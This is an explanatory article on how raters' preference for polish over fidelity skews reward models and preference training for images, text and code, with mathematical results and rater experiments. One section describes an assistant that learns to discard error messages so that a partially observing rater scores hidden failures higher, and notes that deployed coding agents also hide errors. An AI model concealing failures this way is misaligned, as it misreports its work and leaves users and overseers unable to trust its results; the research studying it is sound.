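# When raters prefer polish to accuracy: evidence from AI-generated images, text and code

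## Polish, fidelity and how a rater's choice becomes a reward

Many requests to generative AI models for images, prose or computer code have no answer key, so developers rely on raters. A rater, which may be a person or another model, compares two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Developers use large collections of these picks to train new models and to rank finished ones. Training on these picks is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

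A rater may prefer an output for its polish, its fidelity or both. Polish means surface qualities such as smooth texture, fluent wording, a confident tone, neat formatting or tidy code. Fidelity means agreement with whatever the output should match. The two often go together, and then raters' choices are a fair guide to both. The difficulty arises when one output is more polished and another is more faithful.

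Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, compare two generated faces. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, made the first from a prompt for an attractive face. It has misshapen irises, unnatural teeth and skin that is far too smooth. GPT-Image-2, a generator from 2026, made the second from a blurred copy of the first and a prompt for an unattractive face, and it has no obvious defects. Four reward models (models that predict which output raters will prefer) scored both pictures under the neutral caption "a photo of a face". All four gave the attractive face the higher score despite its defects. The researchers chose this single pair as an illustration and judged its quality by eye.

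In an invented example for text, a user asks when a village bridge was finished, and the surviving parish records conflict, with one giving 1742 and another 1751. One answer states 1742 in a well-written paragraph, while another reports the conflict and leaves the date open. The first answer reads better, but nobody knows whether its date is right.

Polish can also hide errors in code. Suppose a user wants a script that totals a year's sales from twelve files, one of which contains a damaged row. One script skips anything it cannot read and prints a neat table with a total that is too low. Another stops with an ugly error message that names the bad row. Someone who compares the two by running them once may well choose the script that prints the table. That script is a silent failure, meaning that it runs and appears to succeed but does not do the task correctly.

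### Fidelity to what?

An output's fidelity depends on whether it is compared with the world, the user's prompt or a source such as a document or photograph, because it can agree with one and not the others.

Suppose a user asks for a blurred, badly lit photograph of a kitchen. A crisp, sunny picture of a believable kitchen, with taps and cupboards in the right places, has fidelity to the world but little fidelity to the prompt. A murky picture matches the prompt better, but if the fridge has two left doors, it has little fidelity to the world. Now suppose the user uploads a blurred photograph of their own kitchen and asks the model to sharpen it. That photograph is a source, and a sharpened version with elegant tiles that the kitchen never had is unfaithful to it, however realistic the tiles look.

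Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a real example close to the first of these. They wrote prompts that asked for unattractive qualities, including one for a noisy, badly lit picture with no background detail. They then had the reward model HPSv3 score two images against that prompt. One followed the prompt, and the other was a clean image made from a plainer prompt without the requested flaws. HPSv3, whose scores mostly fall between 0 and 15, gave the clean image 11.56 and the one that followed the prompt 0.17.

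People can also prefer images that are less faithful to the world. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) had people rank images from nine combinations of generator and settings, all made from captions of everyday photographs. They compared this ranking with one based on Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. The correlation between the rankings was −0.900, so the images people liked best tended to come from the combinations furthest from real photographs. The researchers suspect that a setting called the guidance scale is responsible. Turning it up makes images more vivid, which people usually like, but also less like ordinary snapshots. The comparison covers only nine combinations, and this explanation is a hypothesis.

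### From a choice to a score

Preference training requires a large set of paired comparisons. Kirstain and colleagues collected theirs through a web application in which a user types a prompt, sees two images, and clicks the better one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the user chooses again. Their training set contained 583,747 judgments from 4,375 users.

To turn picks into something an algorithm can pursue, developers commonly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every output has a score r, and that the gap between two scores determines how often one output beats the other:

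P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half. ImageReward, one of the four reward models, gave the attractive face 0.79 and the other 0.51. The gap is 0.28, so the probability that a rater prefers the attractive face is 1/(1 + e^(−0.28)), or about 0.57. Taken literally, 57 raters in 100 would pick that face despite its misshapen irises. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on their own data, gave 20.52 and 20.03, a gap of 0.49 and a probability of 0.62. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the gap unchanged, so the probability is not affected by whether a model's scores are near zero or near twenty.

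The scores come from fitting. Developers take an existing language or vision model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and feed it the pairs. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, they adjust the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss falls as the chosen output's score rises above the rejected one's. Suppose 70 raters in 100 pick the confident answer about the bridge. The average loss over all 100 picks is lowest when σ of the score gap equals 0.7, which puts the confident answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, above the honest one. The reward model has then correctly reproduced the raters' choices, most of which were for the less accurate answer.

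The formula works the same way whatever "chosen" means. The same loss produces a score that tracks correctness if developers train on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and one that tracks liking if they train on raters' preferences. The score itself doesn't show which of these it measures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this compression of every quality into one number among the formula's limitations, along with a tendency for longer answers to score higher. The basic formula also doesn't allow for ties, though Kirstain and colleagues handled them by splitting a tied judgment evenly between the two images.

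Sparse data is another weakness. The formula suits leaderboards, where a few dozen models are compared with one another thousands of times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a reward model has far fewer comparisons per output and must also predict scores for outputs that no rater has compared. It has to extrapolate from features that past winners tended to have, and polish could easily be one of them.

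Raters also differ from one another, and a single score averages over them. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead groups the Pick-a-Pic judgments by user and fits separate rewards for the 631 users with the most comparisons. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) keeps one score for everybody, but its model outputs a mean and a spread for each image and averages the sigmoid over both, which pulls the probability towards one half when the spread is wide. But the scores in the example of the badly lit picture, 11.56 and 0.17, are so far apart that, with the spread left out, they give odds of roughly 88,000 to 1 in favour of the image the user did not ask for.

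### What developers do with the score

The simplest way to use a scoring model such as PickScore is to generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 images for each of 100 prompts, and human raters preferred PickScore's selection to a single image from the unaided generator 71.4% of the time. The selected images were often both more attractive and closer to the prompt. But when PickScore disagreed with CLIP-H, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption, the researchers found that PickScore often selected the more pleasing image, at times "at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt".

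Developers also use scores to filter training data and to compare finished models. The most consequential use is training itself, in which an algorithm changes the generator so that its outputs score higher. The usual objective has two terms:

maximise: average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The second term, weighted by β, keeps the model near its starting point. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) says the generator should "seek samples the judge prefers, but stay close to the pre-trained reference". That reference is the model before preference training, so the term limits how far the generator drifts but does not check whether its outputs are accurate. Raters' old choices still shape new models. For example, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains image models on the first version of the Pick-a-Pic data.

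A model judge is a general language model that does a rater's work without being fitted to a set of raters' choices. It receives written instructions, the user's question and two answers, then writes a verdict. The textbook reproduces a well-known set of these instructions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. The judge is told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to explain itself briefly before naming a winner or a tie.

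A trained reward model learns its standard from raters' picks, so changing that standard means collecting new picks or retraining. With a model judge, a developer can change the standard by rewriting a sentence of the prompt. The judge's own training still shapes its verdicts, however, and asking it to consider accuracy does not give it the parish records or run the sales script. According to the textbook, model judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on tests built for reward models. The two categories overlap, since some developers train language models specifically to judge.

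### What the raters were told

If a reward model reproduces its raters' choices, its scores depend heavily on the question the raters were asked. That question differed among the main image datasets.

Pick-a-Pic tells raters to "Click the image you personally prefer," as quoted by Mannering and colleagues. The raters also wrote the prompts, so they know what they had in mind, and a user who wanted a murky kitchen can choose one.

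For the second version of the Human Preference Dataset (HPD), contractors ranked images made from other people's prompts. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) includes the guide they were given. Under this guide, raters rank images "from the perspectives of universal and personal aesthetic appeal", considering both match with the prompt and image quality. When one image is more attractive and the other is badly distorted or blurred, the attractive one goes first even if the other fits the prompt better. Raters use the prompt to decide only when two images are about equally appealing. In one of the guide's examples, the prompt is for a cat with two horns. One image shows elf ears in place of horns, and the other is blurred and malformed. By the guide's reasoning, the elf-eared cat ranks first. That is defensible because a malformed cat is of little use, but a rater who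 applied the same rule to a prompt for a blurred image would mark down the correct one.

The rating instructions for ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind ImageReward, come closest to asking about accuracy. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues told raters to assess "image-text alignment, fidelity, and harmlessness". Fidelity meant that an object should have its proper shape and characteristics, such as two legs for Spider-Man or one horn for a unicorn. But the seven-point fidelity scale also rewards polish. Its top mark goes to images with no errors that are "beautiful and coordinated", so a correct but plain picture might not earn a seven. For most tasks, the guide also ranks fidelity and harmlessness above match with the prompt. It makes an exception for an image that fits the prompt clearly better and is only slightly flawed, such as a cat dressed as Napoleon whose head looks a little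 unnatural.

For HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, Ma and colleagues asked raters about aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence. They admitted only raters who agreed with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and trained only on pairs where these raters had more than 95% agreement. This filtering removes careless choices, but Guo and colleagues object that it also removes disagreement, which is where a taste for the unconventional would show up.

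Mannering and colleagues varied the wording in an experiment with faces and found that it matters in practice. But no wording can give raters facts that the screen does not show. A rater who sees two portraits and a caption can notice a sixth finger but cannot tell whether either portrait resembles its subject.

### When a preference for polish is a mistake

Preferring polish is often reasonable. Kirstain and colleagues argue that image generators are mainly used to make fiction, which no camera could capture. Someone who wants an attractive dragon for a book cover is right to choose the better-looking one. Readable code is also valuable, because clear names and a sensible layout help the next programmer and need not change what the program computes.

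Preferring the more polished output is an error when the user asked for something else, or when someone uses or presents the output as a record of fact and the polish has made it less accurate. The clean picture is an error of the first kind, because the user wanted the scene noisy and dark. The bridge answer and the sales script are errors of the second kind, because a reader will repeat the date and an accountant will file the total. Sometimes the user's request conflicts with the need for accuracy. A man who asks for a flattering passport photograph gets what he wanted if the model narrows his jaw, but accuracy should take priority here because the border officer relies on the picture and never agreed to the change.

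A developer might argue that a default which pleases most people is sensible design. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general taste when the prompt leaves the matter open, but not when it conflicts with an explicit request. They also worry about "sanitized reality", in which every generated image is flawless and the images as a whole stop resembling the world. This concern is harder to assess from individual images, since one flattering image of an imaginary person misleads nobody. It has more force when people start to use such images as evidence of how faces or kitchens normally look.

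Whether preferring polish is an error depends on how the output will be used, which raters seldom know. Someone who prefers the smoother of two portraits makes no error if the portrait is for a greeting card. But a reward model trained on that choice may later score pictures for a news site, and the recorded choice doesn't include the intended use.

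## Mathematical results on when looking good and being accurate conflict

When a program sharpens a blurred photograph of a kitchen, the right answer is the picture a steady camera would have taken. But the blur has destroyed detail, and many different kitchens could have produced the same blurred picture, so the program has to guess. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that the most accurate guesses generally do not look like real photographs, and that a program has to give up some accuracy to make pictures that pass for real. Separate theoretical work deals with raters who cannot see everything a model did.

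### Accuracy and naturalness in restored images

X is the true picture, Y is the blurred one and X̂ is the program's restoration. Distortion is the average of some distance Δ(X, X̂) between the restoration and the true picture, such as the squared difference in brightness over all the pixels.

Naturalness is a property of the whole set of restorations. Blau and Michaeli call it perceptual quality and measure it by a distance d between the distributions of real and restored pictures, which is zero when the two match. A program that ignored the blurred picture and returned a random photograph of another kitchen would produce perfectly natural outputs, even though they would almost always be wrong.

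This distance limits how well an observer can tell restored pictures from real ones. An observer sees one picture, which is equally likely to be real or restored, and has to say which it is. If d is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, the best possible observer is right with probability ½ + d/2. When the distributions match, d is 0 and even that observer is right only half the time.

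Blau and Michaeli then ask how natural the outputs can be if the average distortion must stay within a limit D:

P(D) = the smallest d over all restoration methods whose average Δ(X, X̂) is at most D

They prove that P(D) never rises as D grows, because a looser limit still allows every method that a tighter one did. They also prove that P(D) is convex if d is convex in its second argument, as most common distances are. Because of this convexity, a program that is already very accurate must sacrifice a lot of naturalness to become slightly more accurate, and a program that is almost perfectly natural must sacrifice a lot of accuracy to become slightly more natural.

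Both parts would also hold if P(D) were zero everywhere, which would mean there was no conflict. Blau and Michaeli use a further argument to show that this is rare. They assume that the blurred picture does not fully determine the true one and that only one method achieves the lowest distortion. Minimising a distance Δ may then produce natural outputs for one mix of images and blur, but some arbitrarily small change in that mix will stop this from happening. A better choice of Δ therefore cannot remove the conflict in general. In their tests, the conflict was milder for distances that compare what pictures show than for those that compare pixels.

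They demonstrated the problem on noisy pictures of handwritten digits, mixed with some blank pictures. The method with the lowest squared error averages everything the original might have been, which produces a grey smear when several digits are possible. Picking the single most probable original avoids the smear, but this method returned more and more blanks as the noise increased, because one picture in eleven was blank, while each individual digit image had a probability of only 1 in 59,400.

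### How much accuracy naturalness costs

Blau and Michaeli also proved that some method with perfectly natural outputs has a squared error at most twice the lowest possible.

To prove this, suppose the program picks at random among the pictures that could have produced Y, in proportion to their probability given Y. Given Y, the true picture and the program's pick are then independent draws from the same distribution. Each lies at an average squared distance of D_min from the mean of that distribution. Because the draws are independent, the average squared distance between them is the sum of these two distances, 2 × D_min. The picks are perfectly natural because they follow the same distribution as real pictures.

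Real systems have come close to this figure. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge images fourfold. The programs with the most natural outputs had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, or nearly twice the squared error. *Fast Training-free Perceptual Image Compression* (2025) similarly reports that, for compressed pictures of bedrooms, the gain in naturalness began to level off once the squared error had roughly doubled.

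A case with a single number shows the whole trade. Let X be how much longer or shorter than average a person's nose is, in units that give X a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A blurred photograph yields a measurement Y = X + noise, and the noise also has variance 1. Consider restorations of the form aY:

squared error = 1 − 2a + 2a²

variance of the outputs = 2a²

The error is lowest at a = ½, where it equals 0.5. But the variance of Y/2 is also only 0.5, so the restored noses vary less than real ones. Someone who knew both distributions could tell a restored nose from a real one 58% of the time. Multiplying Y by 1/√2 instead gives the outputs a variance of 1, the same as real noses, but raises the error to 0.586.

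The steepness at the accurate end is clear here, since moving from 0.5Y to 0.6Y adds only 0.02 to the error but raises the variance from 0.5 to 0.72.

Is Y/√2 the best that a perfectly natural method can do? *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates a formula that Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021 for squared error, with naturalness measured by the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two centred normal distributions, that distance is simply the difference between their standard deviations. The formula is

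lowest error at distance P = D_min + (max{P* − P, 0})²

where P* is the distance for the most accurate method. Here D_min is 0.5 and P* is 1 − √0.5, or 0.293, so a perfectly natural method (P = 0) has an error of at least 0.5 + 0.086 = 0.586. No method can beat Y/√2, however elaborate. Picking at random among the possible originals would give an error of 1.0, so the doubling is an upper limit that this case does not come near.

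*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) covers compression, where an encoder chooses what to store. In this setting, a stricter standard of naturalness increases the error. If each number only has to look natural on its own, the paper's formula for a normal distribution again gives an error of 0.586 when the lowest possible error is 0.5. If whole long sequences have to look natural and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers, the error is exactly twice the minimum.

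### A rater who likes the average best

Raters may want something other than naturalness. Suppose a rater finds the average nose the most pleasing and gives a nose of length x, where 0 is the average, the score −x²/2. Up to a constant, this score is the logarithm of how probable that nose is among real people. Blau and Michaeli mention log-probability as one way to score a single image without seeing the original. The output with the highest score is the average nose, whatever the photograph shows.

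| Method | Squared error | Variance of outputs | Best observer's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 58% |
| 0.6Y | 0.52 | 0.72 | 54% |
| Y/√2 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Random pick given Y | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.4Y | 0.52 | 0.32 | 63% |
| Always 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Giving everyone the average nose has an error of 1 and no variance. It is less accurate and less natural than Y/2. Yet the rater's average score is 0 for this method, −0.25 for Y/2 and −0.5 for every perfectly natural method, so the rater ranks the methods in reverse order of naturalness.

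A weaker preference for outputs near the average also shifts the results toward the average. Suppose the reward is −(X − X̂)² − X̂²/4, which gives accuracy most of the weight and adds a small bonus for being near the average. The method that maximizes this reward is 0.4Y. It has the same error as 0.6Y, but its outputs have less than half the variance. Compared with the most accurate method, it is both less accurate and less natural.

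Blau and Michaeli say that one method dominates another when it is better on both measures. Y/2 dominates the average nose, so the average nose is not a point on their curve. The theorem concerns methods at the limit of what is possible, where improving one measure must worsen the other. Idealised outputs can be far from that limit, in which case a developer could improve both. To defend flawless skin by citing a proven conflict between looks and accuracy, a developer would first have to show that the system is near the limit.

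The Pick-a-Pic rankings are more consistent with the rater who likes the average than with one who rewards naturalness, since people tended to prefer images that were further from real photographs. But the comparison is loose. A prompt for a kitchen has no single true picture, so distortion in Blau and Michaeli's sense is undefined.

Their own method for approaching the curve avoids this problem. They trained a program to minimise distortion plus λ times a second penalty, which comes from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the program's outputs from real images. A discriminator trained on noses would soon learn that real ones vary and would detect a program that always returned 0, whereas a rater who sees one average nose has no reason to object to it.

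### Accurate and natural translation

Translation differs from restoration because the input and the output are in different languages. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, adapted the theory to it. They define accuracy as the negative of an average distance Δ, which is small when a translation keeps the meaning of its source text or of a trusted reference translation. They define naturalness as the negative of a distance D between two distributions. One is the distribution of everything that the system writes, and the other, R, is a distribution of ordinary text in the target language. Their central function is

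A(N) = the highest accuracy of any system whose naturalness is at least N

Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that A(N) never rises as N rises, and that it is concave if D is convex in its first argument. These are the same two properties as before, restated because higher values are now better.

Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The translation "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits the fact that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd. Japanese honorifics are hard to translate for the same reason, since an English version that spelled out every social relation between the speakers would be full of strange paraphrases.

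Whether there is a conflict depends on how researchers choose R. If they defined natural English as whatever the most accurate system writes, that system would be perfectly natural by definition. Flamich and colleagues reject this choice because the naturalness of an English sentence should not depend on whether it was translated from German or Japanese. They argue that if R is chosen independently, the most accurate system's output is so unlikely to match it perfectly that some conflict exists in virtually every practical case. The theorem does not show how large the conflict is, but they expect it to be small for closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan.

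To draw the curve, they used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to generate 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in a test set from WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual translation competition. They scored accuracy with two automatic metrics and naturalness by the probability that another language model, Gemma 2, assigned to the text. For each sentence they kept the translation with the best weighted sum of the two scores, and repeated this for many weights. The resulting curve falls and is concave, as the theorem predicts. This is weak support for the theorem, because choosing by a weighted sum produces a curve of that shape for any two scores that sometimes rank different translations first.

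Their measure of naturalness also has a weakness, as in the nose example: a plain probability score would keep rising even if a system wrote German more predictable than real German. None of the systems they examined had reached that point. Real German news text was more probable under Gemma 2 than any system's output, so for these systems a higher probability did mean a closer match to real text.

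The results for actual competition entries are more informative. Professional annotators had marked the errors in each translation using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that counts errors of meaning and errors of fluency separately. Accuracy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems, but among the strongest, higher accuracy tended to come with lower fluency, most clearly from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. A system from the company Unbabel had the best automatic scores but not the best human ones. Flamich and colleagues conclude that Unbabel had optimised it for Comet, an accuracy metric, and that its fluency suffered.

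### Which way translation metrics lean

When accuracy and fluency conflict, a rater may favour either, but in translation raters usually favour accuracy. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares several authors with the first paper, examined five sets of MQM ratings from 2023 and 2024. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was better on meaning (adequacy) and the other on fluency. A metric that outputs a single score can match only one of these rankings.

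The metric CometKiwi 22 XXL agreed with the adequacy ranking on 78% of such pairs, the older word-overlap metric BLEU on 71%, and MetricX-24 on 64%. The main exceptions were scores built to measure fluency. A language model's probability score agreed with the adequacy ranking on only 38% of pairs, and a metric the researchers trained solely on fluency errors agreed on 22%.

The human ratings also favor adequacy. The total MQM score, which adds up both kinds of error, agreed with the adequacy ranking in 86% of these pairs. This is partly because the score that varies more has more effect on how the totals rank. If all entrants wrote equally fluent German, for example, only their adequacy scores would affect the ranking. Across the five sets, adequacy scores had an average variance of 0.36, against 0.12 for fluency.

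The lean therefore depends on who enters the competition. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, measure it by adequacy's share of the two variances:

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

For the variances that Shayegh and colleagues report, this gives values from about 0.69 to 0.88 across the five sets. The 2025 paper tried to even out the balance by adding artificial systems assembled from the best and worst translations of each sentence. Shayegh and Kazemi object that such systems don't resemble real ones. They also point out that nobody knows the true mix of translation systems, so there is no neutral balance to restore. They instead let researchers choose β and reach it by weighting real systems unequally.

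These ratings come from experts who look for errors with the source text in front of them. That task is very different from picking the nicer of two images, so the two probably don't produce the same preference for polish.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the restoration problem, the program lacks information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which an AI assistant has full information and the rater sees only part of what it did. The person who compares two sales scripts by their printed tables is such a rater.

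Let s be everything that happened in one attempt at a task, and let G(s) be the return, meaning the total reward that the rater would assign with full knowledge. The rater sees only some record o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which events could have produced it. The return as it looks to the rater is

G_obs(s) = the average of G over the events that the rater thinks possible, given o

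The rater then chooses between two attempts with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to G_obs. Preference training fits its scores to these choices as though the rater had seen everything. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, this training recovers G_obs up to a constant if the same events always leave the same record. Training therefore favours whatever looks best in the record. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes ordinary RLHF in the same terms.

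Lang and colleagues split the gap between G_obs and G into overestimation, when an attempt looks better than it was, and underestimation, when it looks worse. They then define two faults by comparison with a reference way of behaving, which in their theorem is the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation: average overestimation is higher, and so is the average return as it looks to the rater.
- Overjustification: average underestimation is lower, but so is the true average return. The assistant pays a real cost to make its good work visible.

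Neither definition requires the assistant to intend anything. The paper's everyday example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

Theorem 4.5 compares behaviour that only looks best to the rater with behaviour that is truly best but does not look best to the rater. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because the apparent return equals the true return plus overestimation minus underestimation. If one behaviour has a higher apparent return but a lower true return than another, its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower.

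### The installer that hides its errors

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an assistant that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Success earns 10 more points and failure loses 5. The assistant can also add a short command that discards error messages. A hidden failure loses 5 + r points because the rater dislikes it more than an open one.

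Suppose that the CUDA installation succeeds half the time and r is 1. An open failure leaves a total of 1 − 5 = −4 points, and a hidden one leaves 1 − 6 = −5. But after a hidden failure, the rater sees a log that shows only a successful driver installation. The assistant would have left the same log if it had stopped after installing the driver, for a total of 1 point. A rater who thinks the two explanations equally likely values this log at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2, and so rates the hidden failure above the open one.

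Averaged over successes and failures, the honest method is worth 3.5 points and appears to be worth 3.5. The hiding method is worth 3.0 points but appears to be worth 4.5, so training selects it. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5 points.

More suspicious raters would help, because training favors hiding errors when the rater's probability that a silent log conceals a failure is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure of a concealed failure before training favored open logging.

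Too much suspicion causes the other fault, overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the right decision is to stop after the driver and keep 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the resulting log at −4.4. Trying the installation with open logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore favors the attempt, which will probably fail, over stopping, which is sensible but looks suspicious.

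Lang and colleagues trained a simulated assistant on the choices of a simulated rater, and the assistant switched from hiding errors to logging them openly exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the calculation but does not show how real raters behave. Deployed coding agents also hide errors, but their raters and tasks are far more complicated than those in the simulation.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: the rater weighs every possible course of events and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the same events always leave the same record, and training finds the behaviour that scores best on the measure it optimises. Lang and colleagues consider this model of the rater optimistic and expect real raters' choices to cause problems at least as bad. The rater must also be wrong about how the assistant behaves. If the rater knew exactly how likely the assistant was to hide errors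 and reasoned perfectly from that, the apparent and true average returns would be equal, and the assistant would gain nothing by hiding them.

*RLHS* (2025) points to another limit of the analysis, which stops when the interaction ends and so leaves out later harm, such as a bad decision a user makes because of what the assistant concealed.

### How many errors raters must notice

The bridge example can show how detection affects preference training. A rater compares a polished but false answer with a plain, honest one, which scores 0. Suppose polish is worth +1 and a noticed error −2, and raters notice the error 30% of the time. The false answer then scores +1 with the 70% who miss the error and −1 with the others. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its share of wins is

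0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−1) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269 ≈ 0.59

The false answer wins about 59% of comparisons. The break-even point is a detection rate of 50%, because +1 and −1 then balance exactly.

Harsher penalties for errors have a limited effect because they influence only the raters who notice the errors. Suppose polish is worth +1 and a false answer always loses when a rater notices its error. Raters who miss the error still choose the false answer 73% of the time, so at a detection rate of 30% it wins 0.7 × 0.731, or 51%, of all comparisons. No penalty can bring that share below half unless raters notice at least 32% of the errors.

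Training can turn this modest majority into a near certainty. A reward model fitted to a 59% win rate scores the false answer ln(0.592/0.408), or about 0.37, higher than the honest one. Suppose a model starts out giving each answer half the time and is trained with the objective that subtracts β times the distance from the original model. (Here β is the weight on that distance, not the variance share from the translation study.) If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual choice, the optimal model's odds of giving the false answer are the original odds multiplied by e^(0.37/β). With β = 0.1, it would give the false answer about 98% of the time.

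Raters still favor the truth when both answers are equally polished. A polished true answer beats the polished false one in 61% of comparisons at the same detection rate, because some raters notice the error. The problem arises when the true answer is hard to polish, as it is when the parish records conflict.

The example assumes that raters who miss the error have no suspicions about the answer, and that polish does not affect how often they notice errors. A rater who had learned to distrust smooth answers would mark the false one down even without finding the mistake. If confident prose makes errors harder to spot, polish gains votes both by pleasing raters and by lowering the detection rate. The 30% detection rate is invented, but experiments have measured how often real raters catch errors.

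## Experiments on human raters

In one experiment, online crowdworkers marked factual errors in only 2.2% of confidently worded answers from language models. The researchers checked a sample of those answers and found factual errors in 24.6%. In other experiments, people judging pictures of faces and food tended to favour the better-looking picture, even over a real photograph.

### Errors in confident answers

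In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They varied the tone with instructions that raters never saw. They asked the models to sound cautious and uncertain in one version and to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in another. A baseline version did not specify a tone.

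Crowdworkers then marked seven kinds of error, two of which concern fidelity. A factual error disagrees with the world, while an inconsistency misstates something in the request, such as the article that the model had to summarise. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with each error were:

| Tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
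|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the tone became more assertive, crowdworkers marked fewer errors while the researchers found more. Even if every factual error the crowdworkers marked was genuine, they caught only about 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in baseline answers and 9% in assertive ones. The baseline and assertive rates are below 32%, the minimum catch rate needed to stop the false answer from winning most comparisons in the invented bridge example.

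The researchers' own percentages come from only about 60 answers for each of five instructions, two of which varied the complexity of the language, and some of those answers were refusals. The percentages are consistent with 6 wrong answers out of 48, 12 out of 59 and 14 out of 57, so the rise in true factual errors may be partly chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their check was not strictly unbiased. The fall in the crowdworkers' figures is more reliable because it comes from up to 300 answers per tone.

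The crowdworkers were asked to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking both answers for every kind of error.

Factual errors also had little effect on overall ratings. In an earlier round with 900 texts, one group of crowdworkers scored quality from 1 to 5 and another marked errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. In the round with varied tones, answers that seemed more assertive received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Confident wording may not be what raised the scores, since good answers may sound more confident. All these figures are for models from 2023, and raters may do better or worse with the errors of current models.

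Hosking and colleagues cite a related 2023 study in which Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to coding questions with human ones. People preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, although 52% of its answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. Because their result is about wording, it does not show whether neat code alone would hide a mistake such as the sales script's missing row.

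### Attractive faces and image quality

Raters cannot check a picture of an unknown face against any fact, so it is hard to tell whether someone who prefers an attractive face is judging the face or the image. Mannering and colleagues tried to separate the two by misleading their participants. They recruited 51 people through the online platform Prolific and kept the data from 47, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces.

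Each set contained two photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and two images from RelayDiffusion, a generator of similar faces. Participants believed that AI had generated all the faces. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

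The researchers compared each participant's rankings of the two photographs in a set. Neither photograph contains generation errors, so such errors cannot explain why one ranked higher. For each participant, the researchers averaged the difference in attractiveness between the higher-ranked and lower-ranked photographs. Participants tended to favour the face they found more attractive under both the fidelity wording (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic wording (p = 0.0006) of the instructions. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if attractiveness were unrelated to the ranking.

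Asking about fidelity rather than aesthetics reduced the preference for attractive faces (p = 0.028) but did not remove it. Participants who took longer also showed a weaker preference, although this trend was not statistically significant.

One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so someone who had just put a face first may have given it a higher rating to match. Lighting could also explain the result, since flattering light can make both a face and a photograph look better. The researchers did check for blur, and none of the photographs they used carries the collection's "blurry" label.

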